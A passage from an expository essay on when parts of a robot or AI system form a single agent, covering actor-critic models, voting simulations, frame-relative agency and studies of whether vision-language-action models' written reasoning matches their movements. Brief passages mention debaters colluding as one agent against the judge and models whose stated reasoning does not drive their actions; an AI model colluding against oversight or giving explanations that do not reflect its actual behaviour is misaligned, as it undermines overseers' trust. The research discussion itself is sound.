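for each action, and the actor picks the action with the higher value. An agent that simply maximised its expected reward would compare the same two numbers, so the models agree whatever the probabilities are. In the kitchen, state 1 could be a firm grip. Suppose the handle gives a firm grip 90% of the time and the rim 60%, and the pan reaches the rack 95% of the time with a firm grip and 10% without one. The values are then 0.865 for the handle and 0.61 for the rim, and both models predict that the robot will use the handle.

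In Jørgensen and colleagues' construction, ω translates interventions on the action, the state and the reward into the coarse one-agent model, but not interventions on the critic. Freezing the critic has no counterpart in that model, so the frozen critic in the table doesn't refute it. It only shows that anyone who might freeze the critic needs the detailed model.

The construction also assumes that the critic's predictions are right even for actions the actor never takes. The critic's utility doesn't require this, since W depends only on the rating of the action taken. Suppose the handle works 50% of the time and the rim 20%, and then new pans raise the rim's success to 90% without affecting the handle's. A critic that learned only from what the actor did would still predict 0.2 for the rim, so the actor would never try it, although the one-agent model predicts that the pair would switch.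 Engineers usually avoid this by having the actor occasionally try other actions at random.

Another limit, which Jørgensen and colleagues note, is that their models describe where learning settles but not how it gets there. They add that parts that learn at the same time can cycle without settling. While the critic is still re-learning, the robot drops pans, and the one-agent model doesn't describe it well.

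The same reasoning makes it less odd that, in the previous section, a planner that adapts to task success and an arm controller that adapts only to tracking error counted as two agents. A coarse model could include only the household's request, the arm's movement and the pan's final position. If the household wants pans upside down and the planner learns to send different paths, the pans turn over, much as they would if one agent controlled the whole arm. The coarse model fails if the controller can't produce the best movement, such as letting a heavy pan swing into the rack, whatever path the planner sends. A single agent controlling the arm would choose that movement.

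### Parts that cannot add up to an agent

It would also be useful to know when a group can't be an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove a first result of this kind. Suppose a coarse model is a strong abstraction of a detailed one, and one of its variables stands for a group of parts. That variable is not a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold:

- None of the parts in the group changes how it works in response to changes elsewhere.
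- The coarse model keeps every distinction between the inputs to the group that the detailed model makes.

If no part ever changes its rule, the group's combined response to any given input stays the same in every context, but a non-trivial agent's response has to change. Under these conditions, treating a frozen vision model, a frozen planner and a frozen arm controller as one system can't make them an agent.

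The second condition matters because a coarse model can make a fixed rule appear to change. Suppose a frozen controller picks up wet pans by the rim and dry pans by the handle, and the coarse model records only whether a pan is present. If the household starts handing the robot wet pans instead of dry ones, the robot will appear to have changed how it responds to pans. The same issue came up with the frozen planner that reads "the gripper is oily today", which counts as adapting only in a model that leaves out the message.

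Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like this could help with AI safety via debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. The method could fail if the debaters worked together as one agent with some other goal. The proposition would be of limited use there because it covers only parts that don't adapt. Jørgensen and colleagues leave a more complete theory to future work.

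### A thousand voters and five countries

The actor and critic are a special case because the coarse model drops one of them. To show that many agents can merge into one, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 99 to 412 citizens each, 1,000 in total. Each country votes on a single number, its level of pollution, which avoids the contradictions that can arise when a majority votes on several connected questions.

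Citizen i of country c has the utility

a·q − b·q² − d·Q²

where q is the country's own pollution, Q is the world total, and a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. People gain from pollution at home up to a point and lose from pollution everywhere. The interventions lower a by different amounts for different people, as a tax or a campaign might. The question is whether each country then behaves like a single agent with a utility of the same form, A·q − B·q² − D·Q². If it does, its best level of pollution is

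q = α/2 − δQ

where α is A/B and δ is D/B.

The researchers compared three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their utilities, payments give them an incentive to be honest, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the middle vote wins. Under the random dictator rule, one randomly chosen citizen decides for the country.

For the first two rules, they estimated δ by changing only the preferences of people in other countries and measuring how each country reacted to the world total. For the random dictator, they used the average of the citizens' own values, because the same method would have given a biased estimate. They then trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to convert the changes in citizens' preferences into a value of α for each country, and tested it on 500 more. As a baseline, they predicted that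 pollution would stay at its levels from before any intervention. The errors below are mean absolute errors summed over the five countries.

| Voting rule | Baseline error | Error with countries as agents | Compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9.3% higher |

The first result was certain to be good because adding up the citizens' utilities gives a utility of exactly the form assumed for the country. The one-agent description is therefore exact, and the remaining error comes from the neural network. Median voting is a more informative test because median votes need not match the choices of a utility maximiser. Jørgensen and colleagues take the low error as a sign that they can.

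This evidence is fairly weak, though. The network received the changes for all 1,000 citizens and could output any five values of α. Rearranging the equation above gives α = 2(q + δQ), so for any five pollution levels there are five values of α that reproduce them exactly. A network good enough at finding these values could make almost any predictable voting rule look like five rational countries. A stronger test would have compared it with a network that predicted pollution directly, or let each country's α depend only on its own citizens.

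The random dictator result is also hard to interpret. After the draw, each country does act as one agent, the dictator. The model couldn't predict the outcome because it had no information about who would win the draw. The definition of abstraction compares probabilities, but the network gave one number per country, so it couldn't have represented a lottery even if a lottery was the right description. The paper presents the simulation as a proof of concept, and it works as an illustration of how to run such a comparison.

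### Is agency relative to a frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, claim that every measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame. They use four conditions for agency, based on those of Barandiaran and colleagues: the system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt in light of that goal. They argue that checking any of these conditions first requires a choice that the system itself doesn't settle.

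The boundary between an agent and its environment can be drawn in more than one place. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick in someone's hand, which may be part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. The computer scientist Nan Jiang found that the boundary can also be drawn in different places inside a single neural network. The agent could be the whole network and its random-number generator, or only the last few layers. In the second case, the early layers belong to the environment, and the agent observes their output. Jiang shows that important quantities, including the optimal policy, can change with the boundary.

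Suppose the early layers of the kitchen robot's arm controller produce the same numbers for wet and dry pans. The best policy available to the last layers then treats all pans alike, while the best policy for the whole network would grip wet pans harder. An engineer could therefore find that the agent acts optimally if she counts only the last layers as the agent, but not if she counts the whole network.

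For the source of an action, Abel and colleagues contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it. They then rely on the finding of Kenton and colleagues that the answer depends on which variables are in the causal model. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a designer's blueprint, the thermometer that somebody builds from it, and whether the thermometer's readings are correct:

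- In a model with all three, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the utility.
- In a model without the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer.
- In a model without the readings, the thermometer becomes the utility, because the designer draws the blueprint to get it.

Each of these models contains exactly one agent, so the example doesn't establish Abel and colleagues' stronger claim that some choices of variables reveal an agent and others don't. That claim is true, but in a rather uninteresting way, since a model containing only the blueprint has no agent. When a reader of a 2022 post about the work of Kenton and colleagues asked how much work the procedure takes, Zachary Kenton suggested merging variables. He had no results on this, but he expected that merging would generally not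 affect whether a model contains any agents, though it could change how many.

Whether a system has a goal depends on the observer, because every system behaves as if it had some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves as if that were its goal, and a rock behaves as if its goal were to convince everybody that it is a rock. An observer can dismiss such goals only with a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that help explain the behaviour. Whether a system adapts also depends on the observer. A frozen policy produces different movements for different images, which one observer may count as adapting and another as following a fixed rule.

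Since an agent must meet all four conditions, Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is relative as well. This follows only if an observer can make the four choices more or less independently. Otherwise, a rock might have a goal in some frames and adapt in others, but never do both in the same frame. The rock would then not be an agent in any frame. Abel and colleagues say that their argument is purely philosophical, and they leave a precise definition of a frame, with a proof, to future work.

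The argument about boundaries is stronger for robots than for living cells, because cells arguably produce their own boundaries, which Barandiaran and colleagues required of agents. Abel and colleagues anticipate a different objection, that moving the boundary only changes which system we are discussing. They reply that their case doesn't depend on the boundary alone.

### Relative but not arbitrary

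Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than calling agency relative. Speed is relative, but a claim about it can still be wrong. A train passenger may be moving at 0 kilometres per hour relative to the seat and 100 relative to the track, and it would then be false to say 40 relative to the track. Similarly, once the variables and interventions are chosen, whether the one-agent model predicts what happens is a factual question. The model failed for the pair that could get stuck on both choosing 0, and it would fail for an actor whose critic never learned about the rim.

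The comparison with speed isn't perfect. Physicists can convert a speed from either frame to the other, but researchers can't recover the critic's predictions from the coarse model, though they can derive the coarse model from the detailed model of the actor and critic. This gives the detailed model some priority, because researchers can use it to answer every question that they can answer with the coarse one. But it still represents the critic as one variable, when the critic may be a network with millions of weights. A model of every weight would be more detailed still, but useless for most purposes.

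Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame. One option they mention comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that something is an agent if it is useful to understand it as one. They suggest turning this into a rule that favours frames with more predictive or explanatory power.

An engineer could list the changes that people might make to a robot, then use the coarsest model that predicts the results of all of them. If the only changes are new pans and new requests, and the whole robot re-learns each time, the actor and critic can count as one agent. If a supplier might update the critic overnight without changing the actor, the engineer needs to count them as two. The list depends on the engineer's purposes, but two engineers with the same list should agree about whether a given model predicts the results of every change on it.

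In the same online discussion, Ryan Carey, who also works on causal models of incentives, argued that applying Kenton and colleagues' definition to a physical system requires someone to say what counts as a policy. He asked whether a spinal reflex is one, and doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, replied that the reflex would have been different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution. His answer depends on including evolution in the description, much as the answer for the frozen arm controller depended on including the factory.

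### Agents made of agents

Some AI safety researchers, including Jan Kulveit, want a general theory of agents that consist of other agents. Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems of humans and AIs, discussed the subject with Filan (2024) in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. In *Hierarchical Agency*, a dialogue with the AI model Claude, he argues that AI safety lacks a good mathematical account of systems in which it is useful to treat both the whole and its parts as agents. His first requirement for such an account is that it use the same type of object at every level. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract would fail, because a contract isn't an agent.

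The voting model of Jørgensen and colleagues meets this requirement, since citizens and countries have utilities of the same form and respond rationally to what others do. But Kulveit also wants to describe relations between levels, as when a company wants its employees to be more loyal. The voting model can't represent a country's wishes about its own citizens, because once it includes the country, it no longer includes the citizens.

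The AI researcher Richard Ngo has a related proposal, *coalitional agency*, which treats the goals of an advanced AI as subagents that look after their own interests and understand their situation. They bargain with one another and with a further goal of making the whole set of goals more systematic. Outside incentives affect each goal's bargaining position but don't control the result. Ngo compares this to the United States, which began as a coalition of states and has balanced their rights against central power ever since.

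Ngo calls the idea speculative and vague, and raises objections to each assumption himself. Researchers already disagree about whether AIs understand their own situation. The claim that subagents do is even more speculative, and it is less plausible for simpler subagents. Training may change an AI's goals without the AI having any influence over the change. It is also unclear what would make a bargain binding, since a later and more capable version of the system could find old promises burdensome and break them.

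Ngo worries that if every subagent has a say in every decision, the boundaries between them break down and the whole works less and less well, as happens in some ageing organisations. This applies directly to modules. He suggests giving subagents clearly separate areas of responsibility or reorganising them from time to time. He also prefers the term "coalitional" to "hierarchical", because a hierarchy can consist of layers that do quite different jobs, while a coalition tends to consist of smaller coalitions. The kitchen robot is hierarchical in this sense but hardly a coalition, because its planner and emergency stop are on different levels and the stop has no interests to bargain over.

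One critic of Kulveit's dialogue replied that people since Minsky have considered whether the mind is a collection of agents, and that it mostly doesn't seem to be. In the critic's view, the parts of a mind can be modeled as agents, but doing so isn't very useful. The critic expected the first human-level AIs to be similar, with separate components that have different abilities but few that are worth describing as agents. Kulveit expects such systems to be composite in much the way a human mind is. He adds that the whole need not be more powerful or more like an agent than its parts.

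Another reader sketched a case in which agency disappears at the higher level. Two players each flip a coin to decide what to do. Each could have a reason to do this, since the other player would take advantage of any predictable choice. The pair has no such reason, because someone who controlled both players could pick the outcome they liked best and would never do better by leaving it to chance. The coin flips therefore make sense as the choices of two separate agents, but not as the joint choice of one.

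Kulveit and his critic both ask whether it is useful to describe the parts as agents, but they disagree about how often it is. For a robot, the answer can differ from one part to the next. We can predict what a frozen vision model will do by knowing that it lists the objects in the image, and adding that it pursues accuracy doesn't improve the prediction. The critic in an actor-critic system keeps learning, so describing it as pursuing accuracy helps us predict that it will lower its rating of the handle after the household buys pans with loose handles.

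## Agreement between beliefs, plans and actions

A robot's parts can contradict one another whether or not it is useful to call them agents. The kitchen robot's vision model might list a pan as being on the floor while the planner's record still has it on the rack. Under the agreement test, parts make up one agent to the extent that the whole keeps its beliefs, plans and actions consistent and corrects conflicts. A belief here is a representation of how things are, such as an entry in the object list. A plan is a series of steps, and an action is a movement.

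Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, offer a precise version of the consistency requirement. They study driving models that write out their reasoning, a "chain of thought", before they steer. Let o be the camera images, z₁ the written description of the scene, z₂ the reason for the manoeuvre, z₃ the chosen manoeuvre and a the car's path. R(u, v) is 1 if v is consistent with u and 0 if it isn't. The consistency of the whole is

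F = R(o, z₁) × R(z₁, z₂) × R(z₂, z₃) × R(z₃, a) × R(z₂, a)

so one broken link makes it 0. If each link held 90% of the time, independently of the rest, all five would hold only 59% of the time.

The formula doesn't account for whether a robot corrects its beliefs. Suppose two robots falsely believe that a pan is on the rack. One finds no pan there, searches the kitchen and updates its record, while the other keeps reaching for the rack. The first is a better candidate for a single agent.

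### Unity as an achievement

The idea behind the test comes from philosophers who think an agent has to achieve unity. Rovane (1998), in *The Bounds of Agency*, holds that being a person means being committed to achieving overall rational unity within a single point of view, which includes resolving contradictions among one's beliefs and aims. Rovane (2014) adds that this unity always takes effort and will, and that people can achieve it within a whole human life, a group, or part of one life. On this view, a robot's casing doesn't determine where an agent ends.

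Christine Korsgaard, another philosopher, holds that a movement is an agent's action only if it expresses the agent as a whole and isn't just the product of some force at work in the agent. Suppose the planner specifies the shortest route to the sink, but the arm controller swings the pan past the window because its demonstrations happened to include that movement. By Korsgaard's standard, the swing happened in the robot but was not the robot's action.

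Korsgaard also explains that people need unity because each person has only one body to act with, and so has to settle conflicts between motives before moving. But sharing a body isn't enough for unity over time, because a body could belong to a series of agents, each unified only for a moment. The robot arm that two companies rent at different times of day is a similar case.

Neither philosopher was writing about robots, and robots have no obvious counterpart to "effort and will". The nearest thing is probably a process that detects and removes conflicts between the robot's parts.

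### Different words for different hands

Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. In *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness* (1971), Nagel discussed experiments on these patients. Whatever appears in the left half of the visual field goes to the right hemisphere, which mainly controls the left hand and usually can't produce speech. When experimenters flashed the word "hat" on the left, the patient insisted that they had seen nothing, but their left hand picked a hat out of a group of hidden objects. When experimenters flashed "pencil" on one side and "toothbrush" on the other, each hand searched for its own object and rejected the other hand's.

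Outside the laboratory, the same patients behaved much like anybody else. Both hemispheres normally receive nearly the same information, because the eyes move and both ears hear what the patient says. Nagel thought the experiments undermined the idea of "a single subject of experience and action", and concluded that these patients cannot be said to have any whole number of minds.

Bayne (2008), however, argues in *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome* that treating the patients' consciousness as divided in two creates serious problems, and prefers a model in which consciousness switches between the hemispheres. *Split-Brain Cases and the Unity of Consciousness*, a web page and not a strong source, quotes a 2020 review that found perception seems more divided than responding. Patients could report the presence and location of objects throughout the visual field. If that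 is right, the operation disrupts agency less than the pencil and toothbrush examples suggest.

The experiments are still a good model for testing robots, because they gave the parts different information. Suppose the kitchen robot's planner uses a ceiling camera and its arm controller uses a camera on the wrist. Normally the two programs will agree because both cameras show the same kitchen. An engineer could instead feed the planner an old image with the pan on the left burner, while the wrist camera shows it on the right. One robot might stop and compare the images. In another, the gripper might pick up the pan on the right while the planner records that the left burner is now empty.

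### Three modules and a cup

A robot may be inconsistent even if each of its modules is consistent. Suppose three modules together determine whether the robot should grasp an object, and all use the rule that it should do so if and only if the object is a cup and is reachable.

| | It is a cup | It is reachable | Grasp it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Module B | Yes | No | No |
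| Module C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each module's judgments are consistent, but a robot that adopted the majority view on each question would hold that the object is a reachable cup and that it should not grasp the cup. List describes the same pattern in a court with three judges, which lawyers call the doctrinal paradox. The philosopher Philip Pettit argued that any group that forms collective judgments can face this problem, which in its general form is called the discursive dilemma. The simulated countries in the previous section avoided it because each voted on a single number.

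A better voting rule won't solve the problem. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004) discusses List and Pettit's earlier proof that no procedure can always give consistent collective judgments while accepting any consistent set of opinions from each member, giving all members equal influence, and treating all propositions alike. To guarantee consistency, a robot therefore has to give up at least one of these minimal conditions.

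The cost depends on which one it gives up. Suppose each module is right about each premise 80% of the time, and its errors are independent. A majority of three is then right about one premise with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, and right about both with probability 0.896², or about 0.80. The same kind of calculation gives the rest of this table:

| Procedure | Grasps a reachable cup | Grasps at a cup out of reach | What the robot gives up |
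|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on each premise, then apply the rule | 80% | 9% | The majority's view on grasping |
| Vote only on grasping | 70% | 7% | Any shared view of the reasons |
| Let one module decide | 64% | 16% | What the other modules could add |
| Grasp only if all three accept both premises | 26% | 0.4% | Most of the good grasps |

Voting on the premises gives the most successful grasps, but in the dilemma the robot grasps even though two of its three modules would vote against grasping. Voting only on whether to grasp is slightly safer, but it doesn't settle whether the robot should move closer or look for another object. Requiring unanimity makes sense if a mistaken grasp could hurt somebody.

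With a reachable cup, these modules would produce the dilemma about 10% of the time, which is the difference between the first two rows. Adding modules can make the dilemma rarer or more common, depending on their accuracy. A module that is right about each premise 80% of the time accepts both with probability 0.64, so in a large group most modules favour grasping and the dilemma almost never occurs. At 65% accuracy, that probability is 0.42. Most modules then accept each premise but most reject grasping, so the dilemma becomes nearly certain as the group grows. The dividing line is an accuracy of √0.5, or about 71%. List proves general results of this kind.

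Real modules often share a camera and make the same mistakes, so these figures are only illustrative. Engineers also tend to avoid voting. They use the vision model to determine whether the object is a cup, the arm's software to determine whether it is reachable, and the planner to apply the rule. This method always gives consistent results, but the other modules can't outvote a specialist module when it is wrong. To match the 80% in the first row, each specialist module would need to be right about 90% of the time.

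### Whether movements match the stated reasoning

Some vision-language-action models also write out their reasoning, so researchers can compare their words with their movements. DeepThinkVLA, for example, writes a short text before every ten actions. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested it on 1,509 simulated attempts at tabletop tasks. About 81% of the texts stated an intention to grasp or release something. The researchers measured how wide the gripper was open before each of these texts and during the next ten actions. The fingers moved more than 2 millimetres in the stated direction in 9.0% of cases and in the opposite direction in 14.9%, and hardly moved in the other 76.1%.

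A gripper that doesn't move may still be consistent with the text, because ten actions may cover only part of the approach to an object, and a gripper that already holds the object doesn't need to close. Movements opposite to those described are harder to reconcile with the text. When the text called for a release, the fingers closed nearly three times as often as they opened.

Training can make a robot's actions match its written reasoning more closely. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026) reports that the gripper's state agreed with the written reasoning 69.8% of the time before training to align the two, and 91.8% afterwards. The average difference between the written and actual movement fell from 0.40 to 0.17 centimetres.

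A good match doesn't show that the text guides the movement, though. Foutter and colleagues prove that a model whose actions come from its reasoning would pass every consistency check by a perfect judge. But a model could also pass by choosing a path directly from the images and writing a matching explanation. They also had an annotator compare 200 pairs of outputs from Alpamayo, a family of driving models, before and after reinforcement learning (training by reward). The path often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

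### Changing the text

Researchers can test whether a robot's movement depends on the text by editing the text, just as they do with a network's internal states. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, did this with DeepThinkVLA on ten simulated tasks. All the tasks took place in the same scene, so only language determined what the robot should do. The researchers swapped object names in the instruction, the reasoning or both. For example, "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 trials per condition and counted a trial as a success only if the robot did the original task.

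| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written from the correct instruction | 97.3% |
| Correct | Names swapped | 76.5% |
| Names swapped | Written from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Names swapped | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two conditions had the same wrong instruction, but success was 47.8 points higher with the correct reasoning, and it rose on all ten tasks. This is strong evidence that the robot's movements depend on the reasoning text. Trinh and colleagues had expected success in the last condition to come within 5 to 15 points of the first, but the gap was 38 points, so the instruction may also influence movement without going through the reasoning. They also inserted the text in a way that differed slightly from how the model normally runs, and didn't measure how much this affected success.

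The conditions in which only one text was swapped resemble the split-brain experiments, because two sources of information within one system specify different objects. Neither source determined the action every time. A robot that corrected such conflicts might ask the people in the household which object they meant, but DeepThinkVLA can only write its reasoning and move.

Karnik and colleagues edited the same model's reasoning and got a much weaker result. In 100 trials, the model succeeded 86% of the time with its own text, 89% with corrected text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. Reversing action words, such as "grasp" and "release", also gave 91%. None of these differences was statistically significant, though the study was too small to rule out an effect of up to about 10 points. The edits changed the gripper's commands in 19% to 27% of the edited stretches, but these changes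 had no clear relation to the meaning of the edits.

The two studies are partly compatible. Karnik and colleagues left the correct instruction in place, so the model still had another way to find the goal. Trinh and colleagues also found that swapping names in the reasoning mattered most when language alone determined the goal. On three other sets of tasks, the swap lowered scores by only 3 to 6 points.

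Karnik and colleagues then tried to correct the reasoning while the model was writing it. They trained a separate model to estimate whether an unfinished text would end up correct and to steer word choice when that looked unlikely. DeepThinkVLA's accuracy in stating whether it was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but its success rate barely changed, from 78.9% to 78.3%.

The same method worked better on Alpamayo 1.5. Correct reasoning rose from 75.9% to 90.0%, and collisions fell from 15.3% to 10.7% on 300 difficult simulated drives. The total slowing after statements about braking rose from 8.4 to 24.0 metres per second, but the number of these statements more than doubled, so slowing per statement rose by only about 27%. An AI model judged whether the reasoning was correct, and a second AI judge gave lower scores but also found an improvement. By the agreement test, Alpamayo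 1.5 is more unified than DeepThinkVLA, because correcting its reasoning also improves its driving.

### A plan that the arm ignored

Plans don't have to be in words. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, adapted π0.5 so that its planner produced a series of waypoints. Each waypoint specified a target position for the arm, whether the gripper should be open, and how long the movement should take. The action expert then generated the movements. The researchers erased the target by replacing it with the arm's current position, and measured

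S = (typical change in movement after erasing the target) / (typical change from new random noise)

The noise is the randomness that the action expert normally uses to generate movements. S was only 0.6%, whereas swapping the main camera image changed the movements by 281% of the noise level. Erasing every target left the success rate at 91.0% on a set of long simulated tasks. The action expert received the images and the instruction directly, so its training had never required it to use the plan. Anyone watching the robot would have seen a sensible plan followed by a successful movement, and might easily have concluded that the plan caused the movement.

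Xie and colleagues then fed the target into every layer of the action expert. S rose to 348%, but success fell to 15%, because the arm followed the plan and mostly didn't respond to the camera images. When they added noise to the target during training and sometimes left it out, S was 42.6% and success was 96.2%, and erasing the targets lowered success by 7.4 points. These results support including beliefs in the test along with plans and actions, since an arm can follow its plan too closely to correct it.

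The researchers built this planner themselves and trained each version only once, so the results may not hold for other robots. On a physical robot, the final version succeeded in 51 of 60 trials, compared with 46 without the new link to the target. That difference is too small to be strong evidence that the link helps.

Timing can also weaken the link between reasoning and movement. *Fast ECoT* (2025) measures how much a model's movement depends on its reasoning by making it act before the reasoning is finished. If the early action is the same as the final one, the remaining text made no difference. Movement generally depended less on reasoning in a version that let the two run at different times, probably because the text had fallen behind what the robot was doing.

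### Correcting conflicts while the robot works

Few of these experiments give the robot a way to resolve a conflict for itself, but *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) does. The robot model wrote correct plans for all the familiar tasks in one test set, and most of its failures came from movements that didn't carry out the plan. For example, it might plan to pick up the soup and then grasp the cream cheese. Wu and colleagues had the model propose ten sequences of movements for each step and simulated the result of each sequence. GPT-4o, a separate vision-language model, then compared the results with the plan, and the robot carried out the first sequence that matched.

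Success reached 94% to 97% on familiar tasks. It was 45% with a new camera angle and background, more than 17 points above the next best method. The check can't help if none of the ten sequences is any good, and GPT-4o was sometimes wrong about fine contact between the gripper and an object. All the trials were in simulation, where predicting the result of a movement is much easier than in a real kitchen.

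The correction also cannot fix a mistaken plan, because it only changes the movement to fit the plan. If the planner mistakes a glass lid for a pan, the check will help the robot pick up the lid. A fuller correction would sometimes revise the plan or the belief behind it.

### People are inconsistent too

Someone can believe the stove is off, leave the house and then remember turning it on. If agency required perfect consistency, no human would be an agent. Rovane's account avoids this problem because it requires a commitment to achieving unity, not complete success. The person who remembers the stove shows this commitment by going back to check, or at least by accepting that there is a reason to.

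The equivalent question for a robot is what it does after a conflict. In one of Karnik and colleagues' examples, DeepThinkVLA generated text saying that the robot was holding a moka pot and should put it on the stove, although the gripper was empty. A person might make the same mistake, but would normally correct it after noticing that their hand was empty. If a robot's next text described the gripper as empty and its arm went back for the pot, the mistake would be only very weak evidence against the robot being one agent.

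This answer makes the test less exact because it gives no rate of correction above which the parts become one agent. The test is therefore better for comparing two robots than for counting the agents in one. A checking program is also much less than the commitment Rovane has in mind, since a person can recognise a contradiction as a reason to think again. This difference matters for whether a robot is a person, but to be an agent it only has to select its actions in pursuit of a goal.

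### Two agents who agree

Two cooks carrying a heavy pot can agree about where the step is, plan when to turn and warn each other about mistakes. Their beliefs and plans are consistent and they correct conflicts, but they are still two people. Rovane's requirement of *overall* unity explains why. The cooks can move the pot without settling their disagreements about politics or money, so their unity covers only one task. If they unified everything they believed and wanted, Rovane would accept that they had become one agent with two bodies. Other philosophers argue that the cooks could form a group agent and remain agents themselves.

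This reply is less useful for robots, because a planner and an arm controller may have no beliefs or aims outside their task. Two robots built only to carry pots together would have none either. If these two robots corrected each other's mistakes as reliably as a planner and a controller do, the agreement test would give the same result in both cases. It could distinguish them only if the two robots had a conflict they didn't resolve, for example if each tried to save its own battery by letting the other take more of the weight.

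## End-to-end accountability

"End-to-end accountability" can refer to learning or to responsibility. In the learning sense, a bad outcome leads to corrections in every part that contributed to it. If two cooks drop a pot they are carrying, for example, each may learn to grip harder. In the responsibility sense, somebody can trace an action back to its causes, and a person or company answers for it. In the cooks' case, somebody may ask whose mistake it was and who should pay for the broken tiles. The fifth test is about responsibility, but engineers who call a robot "end-to-end" usually mean the way they trained it, and the two senses are easy to confuse.

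### Correction in a network with two weights

Suppose the kitchen robot's planner and arm controller have one weight each. The planner multiplies its input x by w₂ and passes the result, z, to the controller, which multiplies it by w₁ to get the movement a:

z = w₂x

a = w₁z

The error is (a − y)²/2, where y is the correct movement. If x = 1, w₂ = 2, w₁ = 0.5 and y = 2, then z = 2 and a = 1, so the arm moves half as far as it should and the error is 0.5. The gradient for each weight is the rate at which the error changes as that weight increases:

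gradient for w₁ = (a − y)z = (−1)(2) = −2

gradient for w₂ = (a − y)w₁x = (−1)(0.5)(1) = −0.5

Both gradients are negative, so raising either weight reduces the error. If training raises each weight by a tenth of the size of its gradient, w₁ becomes 0.7 and w₂ becomes 2.05. The movement is then 1.435, and the error falls to about 0.16.

The gradient for w₂ contains w₁, because the planner affects the movement only through the controller. Engineers can cut this path with a stop-gradient, which *FineART* (2026) defines as an operation that leaves a number unchanged but has a derivative of zero. The controller still receives z = 2 and the movement is still 1, but the gradient for w₂ is now 0. Training then changes only w₁, so the planner keeps sending the same number no matter how badly the arm moves.

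The two parts can still learn from the same outcome after the gradient between them is cut. The planner could change w₂ at random and keep any change that reduces the error. Raising w₂ to 2.2, for example, would make the movement 1.1 and reduce the error from 0.5 to 0.405, so the planner would keep it. The controller could do the same with w₁. Both would then be learning from one shared reward, without any information about each other's weights. Two robots from different companies, or the two cooks, could learn a joint task this way without becoming one agent.

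### Blocking the gradient on purpose

Requiring an actual gradient would exclude the cooks. The trouble is that some robots seem to work better when engineers block it.

Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* at Physical Intelligence, the company that makes π0 and π0.5. When robot training begins, π0's vision-language part has already learned from images and text on the web, but its action expert starts with random weights. Driess and colleagues argue that gradients from the untrained expert damage what the vision-language part has learned. When they asked π0 to put a spoon in a bin, it picked up a piece of trash instead.

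Their remedy, knowledge insulation, is a stop-gradient between the two parts. Freezing the vision-language part didn't work because it had never learned from robot data, and they report 0% performance when they tried it. Instead they trained it to predict the demonstrated movements as compressed "action tokens", which it can output like words. This training is meant to make the vision-language part's internal states useful for movement, and the robot doesn't use the tokens when it operates. Driess and colleagues think that blocking the gradient is sensible if and only if the model has this extra training.

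Suppose the planner in the small network has a second output, b = vz, that exists only during training, and that v = 0.8. Then b = 1.6, and the gradient for w₂ is (1.6 − 2)(0.8)(1) = −0.32. The planner again gets a correction, even though no gradient has come back from the controller.

The measured benefits are mixed. On a set of physical tabletop tasks, the insulated model scored 0.55, against 0.49 for π0 and 0.45 for π0-FAST, a version that moves by producing action tokens. Each score has a margin of 0.09, so the differences could be due to chance. On four sets of simulated tasks, the insulated model beat π0 on two and lost on two, never by more than 1.2 points. π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to clear a table about equally well. But π0 also lacked the action tokens and the web data, and π0-FAST, which has the tokens, learned as quickly as the insulated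 model, so the tokens probably account for most of the difference.

A fairer comparison is with a model that differs only in letting the gradient through. That model had trouble following instructions to put particular items in a drawer. On clearing a table, it did well after training on one type of robot but completed less of the task after training on many types. With only ten trials per task, this is limited evidence that the stop-gradient itself helps.

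*Wiring Matters* (2026) reports a clearer effect in another design, which adds a part to a vision-language-action model to predict how objects can be handled. Average success was 96.2% with the new part's gradient blocked and 85.5% without the block. The unblocked version did 7.6 points worse than the model without the new part. It could still recognise and reach a unique object perfectly well, but it was worse at following instructions. *LabVLA* (2026), on laboratory robots, likewise reports that letting the movement error train the vision-language part made its representations less reliable.

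Manufacturers differ on whether to let gradients pass between the two parts during training. According to *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026), Physical Intelligence allowed this in π0 and π0.5 but blocked it in π0.6. Figure says it trained Helix with gradients passing between the two parts.

### When blocking makes the robot worse

In *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026) tested action tokens and the stop-gradient separately by training models with and without each, keeping the rest of the design the same. They ran a driving model on 827 simulated scenes and measured how much of the route it completed. They also ran two robot-arm models on three simulated kitchen and tabletop tasks and measured how much of each task the models completed.

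| Model | Action tokens in training | Gradient blocked | Gradient passes |
|---|---|---|---|
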